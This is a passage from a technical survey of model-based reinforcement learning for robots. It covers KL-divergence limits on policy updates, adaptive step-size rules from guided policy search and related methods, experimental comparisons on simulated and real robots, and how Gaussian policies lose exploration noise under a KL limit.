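Rajeswaran and colleagues also ran PAL and MAL on three standard tasks: an inverted pendulum, a hopper and an ant. PAL needed about half as much real data as MBPO on the pendulum and the hopper, and both schemes needed roughly a tenth as much as the other methods, including SAC and SLBO. These comparisons are less controlled than the one between the four schemes, because the curves for MBPO and the other methods came from the MBPO paper. For the hopper and ant, Rajeswaran and colleagues also added the speed of the robot's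 centre of mass to the observations to compute rewards inside the model.

Their theory gives little guidance on the size of the step. They prove that, up to an extra error term, a policy is close to the best possible if the model is accurate on that policy's data and no other policy scores much higher in the model. The extra term measures how differently the best policy would behave in the model and in reality, and no rule for the step size removes it. A cautious agent can therefore settle on a mediocre policy because its model was never trained on data from a better one.

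### When the world or the goal changes

Two further tests, both on the seven-joint arm, show the drawbacks of a cautious policy. In one, Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the length of the forearm after 10,000 real steps, so the model's learned dynamics were suddenly wrong. In the other, they moved the targets to a different region after 8,000 steps, so the policy had to change even though the dynamics stayed the same.

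PAL recovered faster when the forearm changed. It keeps only recent data, so its model was soon trained only on data from the new arm, whereas MAL kept training on data from both arms. MAL recovered faster when the targets changed, because its model was accurate over a wider area and it could optimise a new policy there straight away. PAL had to reach the new policy through a series of small moves, each followed by a new batch of real data, as in the worked example.

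On the claw, PAL's model predicted the faucet's angle better than MAL's early in training, but MAL's model was more accurate by the end, probably because its dataset was larger and more varied. Rajeswaran and colleagues recommend PAL when the dynamics may drift and MAL when the task may change.

### The step sizes behind PAL and MAL

Rajeswaran and colleagues list a step size of δ = 0.05, but their formula leaves out the factor of 2 in TRPO's step length, so the approximate KL of one update is 0.025 nats. That is 2.5 times TRPO's limit, rather than five times. Their pseudocode has no line search, so nothing checks the KL that each update actually produces.

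PAL and MAL both use this step size. They differ in how many steps they take and how they use their data.

| Setting | PAL | MAL |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL per update | 0.025 nats | 0.025 nats |
| Updates per round | 4 | 25 |
| Other numbers of updates tried | 1, 2, 8 | 10, 40, 60 |
| Policy shift if all updates go in one direction | 0.4 nats | 15.6 nats |
| Real steps per round | 5 task lengths, at most 1,000 | 20 task lengths, at most 3,000 |
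| Data kept for the model | Latest 2,500 steps | Everything |
| Training passes over the data | 100 | 10 |

So the cautious scheme takes larger steps than TRPO usually does, and its caution lies in stopping after four of them.

For the same amount of real data, MAL makes about 1.5 times as many updates as PAL (25 per 20 task lengths, against 4 per 5), but PAL learned faster. Some of MAL's extra updates may have exploited the model's errors, but the table shows several other differences that could explain the gap.

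The search over the number of updates is the closest these experiments come to testing the KL limit itself. In the straight-line case, PAL's four options correspond to total shifts of up to 0.025, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6 nats. The 0.4 option worked best, which is a sensible middle value and in the same range as the 0.18 in the worked example. However, they searched coarsely and only on the claw task, and they published no scores for the rejected values.

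They also found that training could become unstable unless the policy started with fairly little random noise. Their initial σ was about 0.37. This is consistent with the formula d = σ√(2δ), by which a KL limit of 0.025 nats lets the mean move by 0.08 units when σ is 0.37 and 0.22 when σ is 1.

The four-way comparison has several confounds. All four schemes used ensembles of models and an entropy term, which rewards the policy for staying random. These can't explain why one scheme beat another, but they may explain some of the advantage over other methods. The reuse of old data is a bigger problem, because PAL and MAL differ in this as well as in the number of updates and the amount of data per round. Rajeswaran and colleagues also don't list step sizes for GDA and BR. GDA might have been much faster with larger steps, so the comparison supports pairing a fast player with a slow one but doesn't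 show how small the slow player's steps must be.

### Limits in current use

Recent work on robots mostly uses PPO or a close relative. A common reason for choosing PPO, given in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), is that the agent can use each batch several times. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot and a humanoid inside a learned model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) does the same from a fixed dataset. *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* (2025) trains teams of agents, and *Dream to Remember* trains the small steering module described earlier.

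Vision-language-action policies are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *WMPO* (2025) trains one inside a learned video model, and *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains instruction-following robots in the same kind of model. Both use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that runs the policy several times from the same starting point and scores each run against the group's average. Two methods without a learned dynamics model are useful for comparison. *FailPatch* (2026) includes a PPO baseline for a vision-language-action policy, and *DIA* (2026) trains diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.

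| Method | Training takes place in | Limit on policy change | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | The environment itself | KL limit 0.01 | 1 per batch |
| Li and colleagues | Learned model | KL target 0.01, clip range 0.2 | 20 per batch (5 passes, 4 parts each) |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model* | Learned model, fixed data | KL target 0.01, clip range 0.2 | 20 per batch |
| *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling* | Learned model | Clip range 0.1 | 5 passes per batch |
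| *Dream to Remember* | Learned model | Clip range 0.01, early stop on KL | Up to 10 passes per batch |
| *WMPO* | Learned video model | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | Batches of 512 runs, learning rate 0.000005 |
| *World-Gymnast* | Learned video model | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | Learning rate 0.000005 |
| *FailPatch*, PPO baseline | The environment itself | Clip range 0.2 | 5 passes per batch |
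| *DIA* | The environment itself | KL target 1 | 5 to 10 passes per batch |

The numbers in the third column are hard to compare because a KL target is looser than a hard limit, and a clip range isn't a KL value. *KLip-PPO* (2026) shows that clipping cuts off the gradient abruptly at the edge of the range, whereas a KL penalty changes it smoothly.

By the earlier Gaussian estimate, a clip range of 0.2 corresponds to a KL of about 0.02 nats, a range of 0.1 to about 0.005, and a range of 0.01 to about 0.00005.

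The same KL also allows a smaller shift per joint on a robot with more joints. If every joint shifts equally, a target of 0.01 allows 0.04σ per joint on the 12-joint quadruped and 0.026σ on the 29-joint humanoid. Li and colleagues nevertheless list one target for both. The much higher target in *DIA* may be less extreme than it looks, because its diffusion policies produce their actions in many stages.

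### What the limits achieved

Li and colleagues come closest to using 0.01 as a limit on the whole round. In each round the agent collects new data with its current policy, updates the model, generates about 410,000 imagined steps and trains the policy on them. If the algorithm meets its KL target, the trained policy stays within about 0.01 nats of the one that collected the latest data.

The policy still exploited errors in the model, and early in training the predicted reward was higher than the true reward. In the tests of continued learning, which used a single simulated environment in place of a real robot, exploitation of small model errors led to more than 20 failures on average. One likely reason is that the model's first six million training steps came from other policies, while the new policy started from scratch, so staying close to the most recent policy did not keep it close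 to most of the data.

The predictions became more accurate during training. The finished policy followed speed commands on a real robot as well as a policy trained by ordinary PPO on 250 million simulated steps, and both had an average reward of 0.90.

When the agent can't collect new data, a KL target of 0.01 per iteration can't stop the policy from drifting away from the dataset over as many as 2,500 iterations. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model* therefore adds a penalty for imagined steps on which the predictions of its five models disagree. Without the penalty, the walking robots collided and fell. The section "Limiting the use of the model instead of the policy" discusses this kind of penalty further.

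*Dream to Remember* has the smallest clip range in the table, but even 0.01σ per iteration could add up to 8σ over its 800 iterations. Its main protection is probably the penalty that keeps the steered actions near those of the frozen policy. The penalty comes from *DiWA* (2025), which combines it with clipped PPO to reduce overfitting to the model's errors. On a real robot arm, training only in the learned model raised success rates on three tasks by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points from 50–55%, with 20 trials per task.

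*WMPO* counts each run as a success or a failure and works in groups of eight runs. If four runs succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.6, so a lone success gets the strongest push. This helps when the success is real but does harm when the video model has made a mistake. In one recorded case, where a robot had to fit a square part onto a stick, the predicted video was accurate until the final frame but missed the part getting stuck. Such prediction errors were rare on the validation data.

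Clipping limits how strongly a single batch can push the policy towards a false success, but a mistake that the video model repeats can push it further with each new batch.

The main advantage of the learned model here is that it allows more updates, because extra runs in the video model take computation but no robot time. One update needs 512 runs, so a budget of 128 real runs allows none at that batch size, and 1,280 real runs allow only one or two. The real-data baseline was therefore also tested with batches one-eighth the size and a learning rate reduced by the same factor.

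The same method can do much better on one robot than on another. *WoVR* (2026) tested WMPO on two robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task. Average success rose from 51.1% to 64.5% on one arm but only from 15.5% to 18.9% on the other, noisier arm. *WoVR* attributes the smaller gain to the model's errors. That is plausible, but the difference between 15.5% and 18.9% is only three successes in 90 trials. The policy also started from a much lower success rate on that arm, and its relative improvement was nearly as large, at about 22% against 26%.

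None of this shows that 0.01 or 0.2 is the right value for a learned model. Li and colleagues compared different lengths of history and prediction for their model, but not different KL targets. The other robot studies mainly varied their penalties. Researchers probably choose these values more out of habit than because they have measured how far each model can be trusted.

### Which experiments isolate the limit

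Measuring the effect of a KL limit requires varying the limit while holding everything else fixed. Several recent studies do this without a learned dynamics model.

*TROLL* (2025) trains language models by reinforcement learning and keeps every update within a KL bound. It compared its default bound of 0.05 with 0.01 and 0.25. The 0.01 bound slowed learning but led to about the same final performance, while the 0.25 bound gave worse results, presumably because the policy moved too quickly. We would expect this pattern from the worked example, but there is no model error here, so the harm must have another cause.

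Two other studies limit the distance from a pretrained policy. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) tested different limits on ten groups of simulated tasks. On most of them, performance stayed level or fell steadily as the limit was loosened, so a tight limit was a safe default. The exception was a puzzle with a larger state space, which did better with a looser limit.

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) found something similar in a giant maze. When the agent began to collect new experience, it adapted more slowly with the limit kept at 0.5 nats than with the limit relaxed to 3 or 4 nats. How much a limit slows adaptation therefore depends on how far the good behaviour is from the starting policy.

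*SPO* (2024) also found that a looser KL limit improved performance, in its case on a simulated ant. Its agent samples many possible futures to find a better policy, and the limit controls how far that policy may be from the current one. Because the limit applies to the result of a search, the experiment does not test how far a policy can move before a learned model becomes inaccurate.

There is less evidence for methods that use a learned model. ME-TRPO's ablations kept the KL limit at 0.01. BREMEN's limits of 0.05 and 0.1 came from tuning, but no scores for the alternatives were published. Serra-Gomez and colleagues varied a KL penalty on its own in a method that plans with a learned model, but most of the benefit came from better value estimates.

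*PROWL* (2026) takes the unusual approach of rewarding a policy for finding situations that a learned world model predicts badly, so that the model can learn from them. It also penalises KL divergence from a frozen pretrained policy, and varies the strength of this penalty. With the weakest penalty, the policy drifted furthest and swung the camera about twice as fast as the policies with stronger penalties. This earned reward because the model predicted the motion badly, but it taught the model little of use. Stronger penalties prevented this behaviour, which is good evidence that a KL penalty can restrain exploitation, but the experiment doesn't measure how much more real data a policy needs under a tighter limit.

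Comparing KL limits across papers can't fill the gap, because other settings have large effects. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapted walking policies for legged robots in a learned model. When imagined rollouts lasted 1,000 steps, success on slippery ground fell from 93.6% to 12.6%. A moderate penalty for uncertain predictions added 16 percentage points over no penalty, while a penalty ten times stronger reduced performance. Differences of that size would easily hide the effect of changing a KL limit from 0.01 to 0.05.

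PAL would be a convenient starting point for the missing experiment. The experiment could vary only the KL per update, from 0.0025 to 0.25 nats, and keep four updates per round, the same amount of real data, the same ensemble and the same rollout length. If the four updates move the policy in a straight line, the total shift would range from 0.04 to 4 nats. Each run would have to record the real return, the predicted return and the actual KL from the data-collecting policy, and each setting would need enough seeds to distinguish it from the others. If the model's accurate range determines the best KL limit, learning should be fastest at an intermediate limit, and that limit should rise with more data per round.

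## Checking the result of a step and resetting the limit

An agent can start with a rough guess at the best KL limit, then loosen or tighten it after each round by comparing the improvement its model predicted with the improvement it got in the real environment. Guided policy search, a family of methods for training robots, has used a rule of this kind since 2015.

### A model that only has to be right nearby

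Levine, Wagener and Abbeel set out the rule in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*. Their robot practises a short movement from a fixed starting position. The controller's action at each time step is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, with coefficients that change between time steps. The dynamics model has the same form, so it can only be accurate close to the movements in its data, and the method therefore includes a KL limit from the start.

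Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current controller on the robot a few times.
2. Fit a linear model for each time step by regression. Data from other time steps and earlier rounds provide a prior, a first estimate that the new data then correct. With this prior, the fit needs fewer runs than the state has dimensions.
3. Find the controller with the lowest expected cost in the model, subject to KL(new‖old) ≤ ε.

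These methods minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. Here ε is a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new controllers' distributions over whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions), not the model error of earlier sections. Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, show that the dynamics cancel out of this divergence because both controllers run under the same dynamics. The divergence is therefore the sum, over time steps, of the average KL divergence between their action distributions. For a five-second movement with 20 actions a second, ε = 1 allows an average of 0.01 nats per step, the same as TRPO's usual limit.

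To solve the third step, the algorithm introduces a multiplier η and minimises a modified cost:

modified cost = cost/η − ln(probability of the action under the old controller)

The second term is large for actions that the old controller would rarely take. A large η reduces the weight of the task cost, so the new controller mostly copies the old one, while a small η lets it change more. With linear dynamics and a quadratic approximation of the cost, this is a linear-quadratic problem, which the algorithm solves exactly in one pass from the last time step back to the first. It then measures the KL divergence between the new and old controllers, raises η if the divergence is above ε, lowers η if it is below, and solves the problem again. Solving it three to five times is usually enough.

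The result is a penalty whose coefficient the algorithm recalculates at every update. In the earlier one-dimensional Gaussian example, the coefficient that makes the update exactly meet the limit is gσ/√(2ε), where g is the slope of the predicted gain. Because this coefficient is proportional to g, the penalty behaves like a hard limit even when a model error makes the slope too steep.

Each round also has only one update, measured from the controller that has just collected the data. The limit on the update therefore also limits the total policy shift, unlike in ME-TRPO.

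### The step rule

In earlier work, Levine and Abbeel had simply reduced ε whenever the cost failed to improve. The 2015 rule can also raise it. It uses three costs:

- the old cost, for the old controller in the old model;
- the predicted cost, for the new controller in the old model;
- the actual cost, for the new controller in a model fitted to its own runs.

The predicted gain is the old cost minus the predicted cost. The shortfall is the part of that gain that was not achieved, which is the actual cost minus the predicted cost. The rule assumes that, if ε were changed, the predicted gain would change in proportion to ε and the shortfall in proportion to ε².

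Suppose the last step used a limit ε and had predicted gain G and shortfall S. A limit x times as large would then have given a real improvement of Gx − Sx². This is largest where its slope, G − 2Sx, is zero, so x = G/(2S) and the new limit is:

ε′ = ε × predicted gain / (2 × shortfall)

Take ε = 1, an old cost of 100 and a predicted cost of 80, so the predicted gain is 20.

| Actual cost | Shortfall | New limit ε′ | Cost the last step would have reached with ε′ |
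|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| 110 | 30 | 0.33 | 96.7 |

The limit stays the same when the robot gets exactly half the gain that the model predicted. If it gets more than half, the limit is too tight, and if it gets less, the limit is too loose. So even with a perfectly tuned limit, the actual gain should be expected to fall short of the prediction in every round, and if the predictions always come true, the steps are too small.

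The assumptions are only approximately right. Levine and colleagues justify treating the gain as linear in ε by noting that KL divergence and expected quadratic cost are both quadratic in the controller's mean and linear in its covariance. But far from the best action, the gain is closer to proportional to the distance the mean moves, and so to √ε. If the shortfall then grows with the square of that distance, the same derivation gives the square of the adjustment factor. The limit would go up fourfold at an actual cost of 85, stay the same at 90 and fall to a ninth at 110. The halfway point is therefore more robust than the exact size of each adjustment, and the published rule makes smaller adjustments than the squared version.

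The rule sets the limit for the next step to the value that would have been best for the last one, which may be a mistake if the robot is about to touch something for the first time. If the last step made things worse, the next round still starts from the worse controller, but with a smaller limit.

### When the result matches or beats the prediction

If the actual cost is 80, the shortfall is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the actual cost is 79, the shortfall is −1 and the new limit is −10, which is meaningless. Even an actual cost of 80.5 makes the limit 20 times looser after one good round.

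The simplest fix is to cap the increase in the limit. For example, the agent could double the limit whenever the shortfall is less than a quarter of the predicted gain, including when the shortfall is negative, and use the formula in other cases. A floor is also useful, because a predicted gain close to zero would otherwise shrink the limit to almost nothing and leave the agent stuck.

A result better than predicted doesn't prove that the model is accurate, because the model may be too pessimistic or the robot may have been lucky. The rule can also be very sensitive to noise, because the shortfall is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 10 and the agent averages five runs, so the average has a standard error of about 4.5. If the true cost is 85, the measured average would typically fall between 80.5 and 89.5, and the formula would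 multiply the limit by anything from about 19 down to about 1. Levine and colleagues calculate the actual cost from the refitted model instead of averaging the raw runs, which smooths out some of this noise, but a cap is still worthwhile.

The algorithm also adjusts the number of runs in each round. It compares the cost that the refitted model predicts for the current controller with the average cost of the runs used to fit the model. If the two differ by more than one standard deviation of the run costs, the next round has one more run, and if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, it has one fewer. For example, if the run costs average 90 with a standard deviation of 6, a predicted cost of 98 adds a run, 92 removes one, and 95 leaves the number unchanged.

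If the step rule shows that the old model failed at the new controller, that is a reason to take smaller steps. Smaller steps wouldn't help if the run count shows that the new model doesn't describe even its own data.

### Results on robots

Levine and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, controlling the torque at each of the seven joints in one arm. The robot learned to stack tight-fitting Lego blocks, thread wooden rings onto a peg, attach the wheels of a toy airplane, push a shoe tree into a shoe and screw caps onto bottles. Each task took 20 to 25 runs. Learning took about ten minutes in total. The robot was moving for three or four of those minutes, and the rest of the time was for resetting it and for computation.

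A Lego controller trained with a fixed target position succeeded in all five trials when the target was 1 cm from its expected position, and in three out of five at 2 cm. A planned straight-line movement never succeeded at 1 cm.

The second half of guided policy search trains one neural network to imitate several of these local controllers, each from a different starting condition. A network trained on four Lego positions succeeded in 17 of 20 trials at those positions and in all 25 trials at five new ones.

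Levine and colleagues say that the step rule made manual tuning unnecessary and learning significantly faster, but they don't show learning curves for a fixed limit. Their results are therefore good evidence for the whole method but weaker evidence for the rule itself.

The method also scales well to larger systems. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of KL-limited update on a five-fingered hand with 24 joints and 40 pneumatic cylinders. The hand's state has 100 dimensions, compared with 14 in the earlier arm experiments. It learned to rotate a tube filled with coffee beans in about 60 runs per controller, or about 12 rounds of five runs, with one KL-limited update at the end of each round.

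### Checking the network as well as its teachers

A local controller may do well while the network that imitates it does badly. Montgomery and Levine address this by measuring each new controller's KL divergence from the network instead of from the previous controller. Each round improves the controllers while keeping this divergence within ε, then trains the network to match them.

"Guided Policy Search via Approximate Mirror Descent" interprets guided policy search as a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that takes a limited step to a better point and then returns to the nearest allowed point, which here is a policy that the network can represent. If the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the network's training problem is convex, the network improves in every round. With real robots and neural networks, the return step is only approximate, and its error depends on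 the KL limit ε.

Montgomery and Levine's bound on that error is too loose to set ε directly. It says that the total variation distance between the distributions of states the two policies visit is at most 2Σ√(2ε_t), where ε_t is the largest KL divergence at time step t. With 100 steps at 0.01 nats each, the bound is about 28, but the distance can't exceed 1. They found that optimising the bound made learning very slow, so they used it only as a reason to reduce ε when the network does worse than expected.

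They compared two versions of the step rule. The "classic" version uses the actual cost of the new local controller, and the "global" version uses that of the new network. Suppose again that the old cost is 100 and the predicted cost is 80. If the controller's actual cost is 85 but the network's is 95, the classic rule doubles the limit ε, whereas the global rule cuts it by a third because the network improves much less than the controller.

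The table shows how often a simulated seven-joint arm inserted a peg into a hole, using data from the local controllers. In the "blind" version, the network isn't given the hole's position and has to find it by feel. The comparison method is an earlier form of guided policy search that adjusts its multipliers gradually over many rounds instead of enforcing a limit in each round.

| Task | Round | Earlier method | Classic rule | Global rule |
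|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 6 | 52% | 63% | 22% |
| | 9 | 52% | 78% | 74% |
| | 12 | 78% | about 70% | 93% |
| Blind peg | 6 | 50% | 58% | 25% |
| | 9 | 58% | 75% | 50% |
| | 12 | 75% | 83% | 92% |

The global rule was much slower at first but ahead by round 12, as we would expect of a more cautious rule that still lets the limit grow. But the blind task has only four hole positions and three training runs, so 83% and 92% are 10 and 11 successes out of 12. When the data came from the network instead, the two rules tied on the blind task at 58%. The new method's clearer advantage is that it is easier to tune. It mainly needs an initial ε, which the rules then correct, whereas the earlier method needed a search to tune four settings that strongly affected its performance.

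Neither rule tests the network on states that the robot didn't visit. Ennen, Bresenitz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Robust Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search via Generative Motor Reflexes* that networks trained this way are reliable only near the trajectories in their small training sets, and that an unexpected disturbance can easily make the robot unstable. A step can therefore pass the cost check even if the new policy would fail when the robot is disturbed.

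### Giving the model only part of the step

Shrinking the limit after a bad prediction protects the agent, but it also slows learning where the task is hardest to model. *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2017) introduced PILQR, which compensates for the smaller step with a second update that doesn't use the model's predictions.

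The second update comes from a model-free method called PI² (path integral policy improvement). It samples actions from the current policy, weights each one by e^(−cost/η) so that lower-cost actions count for more, and refits the policy to the weighted actions. Chebotar and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimising cost under a KL limit, with η as the Lagrange multiplier.

Because the weight is an exponential, it splits neatly in two. If the real cost is the model's estimate plus a residual, then:

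e^(−cost/η) = e^(−estimate/η) × e^(−residual/η)

The linear-quadratic method can handle the first factor quickly, and PI² handles the second. Suppose the model estimates a cost of 20 for each of two sampled actions, but their measured costs on the robot are 20 and 40. The residuals are 0 and 20, which give weights of 1 and 0.14 when η = 10. The second update therefore moves the policy towards the first action, even though the model's cost estimates were equal.

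The algorithm also adjusts the KL limit on the model-based update, loosening it when the residual is small relative to the total cost and tightening it when the residual is relatively large. This check is simpler than the 2015 rule because it measures how wrong the model is without estimating what the best step would have been.

Chebotar and colleagues used a PR2 robot to compare PILQR with the two methods it combines. The tasks were hitting a hockey puck into a goal 1.4 metres away and plugging in a power plug.

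| Method | Hockey | Power plug |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based update only | Hit the puck occasionally, in various directions | 60% success |
| PI² only | Never hit the puck | Never reached the socket |
| PILQR | Hit the puck into the goal consistently | Success in every run |

In both tasks, the dynamics change abruptly at contact, which a linear model can't capture. On the hockey task, the algorithm relied on the model to bring the arm into position and shifted towards PI² for the shot. Each task took 20 to 25 rounds of ten runs, which amounted to less than an hour of robot experience. That is roughly ten times as many runs as the tasks from 2015 needed, but the purely model-based method failed at both contact tasks with the same amount of data.

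In simulation, a neural network trained with PILQR learned to open a door with a twentieth of the data that TRPO needed. These comparisons show that the model-free correction helps when contact makes the model inaccurate, but they don't separate its effect from that of the rule for adjusting the limit.

PILQR needs real runs for its second update, so it uses more real data than a method that trains the policy only on runs simulated by the model. It is most useful when the model is accurate for most of a task but inaccurate at a few critical moments.

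### Holding the KL divergence at a target

Recent methods often fix a target for the KL divergence and adjust a learning rate or a multiplier, rather than the limit, until the measured divergence is close to the target. Robot-training programs that use PPO commonly measure the KL divergence after each small update, cut the learning rate by a third if the divergence is more than twice the target, and raise the rate by half if the divergence is less than half the target. The targets of 0.01 nats in the walking-robot studies discussed earlier are typically used this way.

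*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* adjusts a multiplier λ instead, after every update:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured KL − budget))

The multiplier rises while the policy's KL divergence is above its limit and falls while it is below. The method uses a running average of the measured divergence to reduce noise.

These schemes control how far the policy moves but do not check whether that distance was a good choice. If the target is too loose for the model, they will hold the policy at a distance that is too large. The 2015 rule chooses the distance from the real result and relies on the search for η to keep the controller to it. An agent that trains in a learned model needs both a way to choose the distance and a way to enforce it. ME-TRPO's 70% rule provides neither, as it tests only whether the models in the ensemble predict further improvement.

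### Why the realised KL can exceed the limit

Resetting a limit works only if policy updates stay within it. Zhang, Li and Li (2020), in *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control*, measured how well TRPO and PPO limit policy changes on simulated robots. In each round they set aside 2,048 transitions and recorded the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any of those states. TRPO's limit on the average divergence was 0.01 nats, but the largest divergence sometimes reached about 1 nat, a hundred times higher. For a Gaussian policy with fixed σ, a divergence of 1 nat means the mean shifted by 1.4σ in a single update.

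TRPO was working as designed, because its limit applies only to the average KL divergence across states, and the policy can change far more in a few of them. The measurement doesn't show how many states changed that much.

TRPO and PPO generally had higher maximum divergences than the method Zhang and colleagues proposed. Their method first chooses a target action distribution for each sampled state, within a set distance of the old one, and then trains the network to match the targets. Its largest divergence stayed within the intended limits, and it performed about as well as TRPO and PPO or better on most tasks. Limiting the change in each state is therefore practical and need not slow learning.

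More passes over the same data make the problem worse for PPO. On a simulated hopper, Zhang and colleagues found that extra passes reduced PPO's final performance but not that of their own method. They explain that clipping removes more and more samples from PPO's objective as training continues, after which nothing limits how far the policy moves in those states. This is especially concerning when PPO trains a policy in a learned model.

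A nearly deterministic policy can also cause overshooting. The gradient for the mean action is (a − μ)/σ², which is typically about 1/σ in size, so with plain gradient ascent the mean moves further as σ shrinks. The same movement of the mean also produces a larger KL divergence when σ is smaller. Together, these effects multiply the KL divergence by 16 when σ halves. Optimisers that rescale their gradients reduce the first effect but not the second. ("Keeping exploration alive under a KL limit" explains how σ collapses.) Zhang and colleagues saw PPO oscillate and diverge for this reason on a problem where the best action was always zero. A smaller clip range delayed the instability but didn't prevent it. TRPO doesn't have this problem because its line search rejects steps that are too long.

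A strong enough incentive can also outweigh a KL penalty. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* trains a policy to pick actions that score highly under a learned value function. The policy generates each action from random noise through a series of small steps. The experiments compared using the multiplier λ to weight a KL penalty in the training loss with using it inside the process that generates the action, where a larger λ directly weakens the value function's influence.

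With a budget of 0.1 nats on two robot-arm tasks, the added penalty let the divergence rise well above the budget, and the success rate dropped. The built-in version kept the divergence close to the budget throughout training. The same pattern appeared on all three tasks tested with each of six budgets.

A penalty can adjust too slowly when the value function changes. Suppose a policy is on its budget of 0.1 nats with λ = 1, and the value function suddenly becomes ten times steeper. In the Gaussian example, the divergence rises a hundredfold to 10 nats and returns to the budget only when λ reaches 10. If each update raises λ by 0.01 for each nat over budget, λ takes nearly 500 updates to reach 5, and the divergence is then still 0.4 nats, four times the budget.

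Both ways of adapting λ worked much better than keeping it fixed. With a fixed λ, the training loss on one task exceeded 10²⁰ despite gradient clipping, and the success rate fell from over 80% to almost zero. When trained only on recorded data for 50 other tasks, the built-in version succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 35% for the fixed-λ method it builds on and 46% for the best competing method.

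The paper explains the collapse with a bound. If the learned value function is off by at most ε for every action, and the policy multiplies each action's original probability by e^(β × value) and then rescales, where β sets how strongly the policy responds to value, the error can change the policy by at most 2βε in KL divergence and ½(e^(2βε) − 1) in total variation. The paper calls this an exponential amplification of errors because the second expression grows exponentially with β. That overstates the effect, since total variation can't exceed 1 and Pinsker's inequality turns the KL bound into a limit of √(βε) on total variation. With an error of 0.01, the policy can change by at most about 0.11 in total variation at β = 10, while at β = 100 neither bound rules out a complete change. A policy that responds strongly to a slightly wrong value function can still do disastrously, and a KL budget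 limits the damage.

These results concern errors in a learned value function. The experiments involved no dynamics model, and a budget that suits value-function errors may not suit dynamics-model errors.

### Signs, causes and changes

An agent with a neural-network model can borrow the 2015 rule at no cost in real data, because the next round's data come from running the new policy anyway. It needs the predicted gain over the round, which is the new policy's return in the model minus the old policy's return in the same model, and the real gain, which is the same difference in the real environment. The factor for the next limit is:

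predicted gain / (2 × (predicted gain − real gain))

When a round has many updates, this factor should apply to the total policy shift, which the agent can adjust by changing the number of updates. The halfway threshold comes from linear models and quadratic costs, so it's only a starting point for other models. The agent should record both the largest and the average KL divergence, and measure them on the states that the new policy visits in the model. TRPO's average covers only the old policy's states.

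| Sign | Likely cause | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| The real gain is more than half the predicted gain | The model is accurate enough over the whole step | Loosen the limit, at most doubling it |
| The real gain is positive but less than half the predicted gain | The policy has moved slightly beyond the model's accurate range | Tighten the limit by the factor above |
| The real return falls while the predicted return rises | Model exploitation, or too few real runs to tell | Repeat the runs if the drop is within the noise; otherwise tighten sharply, keep the new data and refit |
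| The model mispredicts the return of the policy that collected its data | The model doesn't fit its own data | Collect more data or improve the model; a tighter limit won't help |
| Ensemble disagreement rises during a round | The policy is reaching states with little data | End the round early and collect data there |
| The ensemble agrees, but the real return is much lower than predicted | The models share a mistake | Tighten the limit and collect data with the policy that failed |
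| The average realised KL is above the limit | The penalty is too weak, the learning rate is too high or there are too many passes | Raise the multiplier, lower the learning rate, stop earlier or add a line search |
| The average realised KL is within the limit, but the largest is far above it | A few states are changing a great deal | Limit the change in each state, or lower the average limit |
| The real return rises safely but slowly, close to the predictions | The limit is tighter than the model requires | Loosen it until the real gain is about half the predicted gain |
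| The real return rises slowly and the KL is at its limit, but the actions barely change | σ has shrunk, so the same KL allows smaller movements | Restore some randomness before loosening the limit |

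## Keeping exploration alive under a KL limit

A policy can use up a KL limit by becoming less random, without changing its average action. In most of the methods described so far, the agent explores mainly through the random spread of its actions, which for a Gaussian policy is the standard deviation σ. A KL limit restricts how much of that spread the policy can lose in one update, but does little to prevent the loss over the hundreds of updates in a round.

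### How a policy loses its randomness

Policy optimisation tends to shrink σ because random actions usually cost reward. Suppose the predicted return falls by c times the squared distance between an action and the best action a*. A Gaussian policy with mean μ then loses, on average:

c(μ − a*)² + cσ²

The second term falls whenever σ falls, so a less random policy scores higher even while its mean is still far from the best action. A false peak in a learned model has the same effect, and the effect is stronger for a sharper peak because c is larger.

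To find out how much narrowing a KL limit allows, take an old and a new policy with the same mean, and let r = σ_new/σ_old. The logarithm of a Gaussian's density at action a is −ln σ − (a − μ)²/(2σ²), plus a constant. KL(old‖new) is the old log density minus the new one, averaged over the old policy's actions. For those actions (a − μ)² averages σ_old², which gives:

KL(old‖new) = ln r + 1/(2r²) − 1/2

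KL(new‖old) averages the opposite difference over the new policy's actions, for which (a − μ)² averages σ_new²:

KL(new‖old) = −ln r + r²/2 − 1/2

Halving σ means r = 0.5, so KL(old‖new) is −0.693 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.81 nats and KL(new‖old) is 0.693 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.32 nats.

TRPO limits KL(old‖new). At a limit of 0.01 nats, the policy's standard deviation σ can fall by about 9% per update, reaching 46% of its original value after eight updates. The KLs of those eight updates sum to only 0.08 nats, whereas halving σ in one step would take 0.81. σ can be at 9% of its original value after 25 updates and below 1% after 50. SLBO, which alternates model and policy updates, runs 800 TRPO updates per round at this limit.

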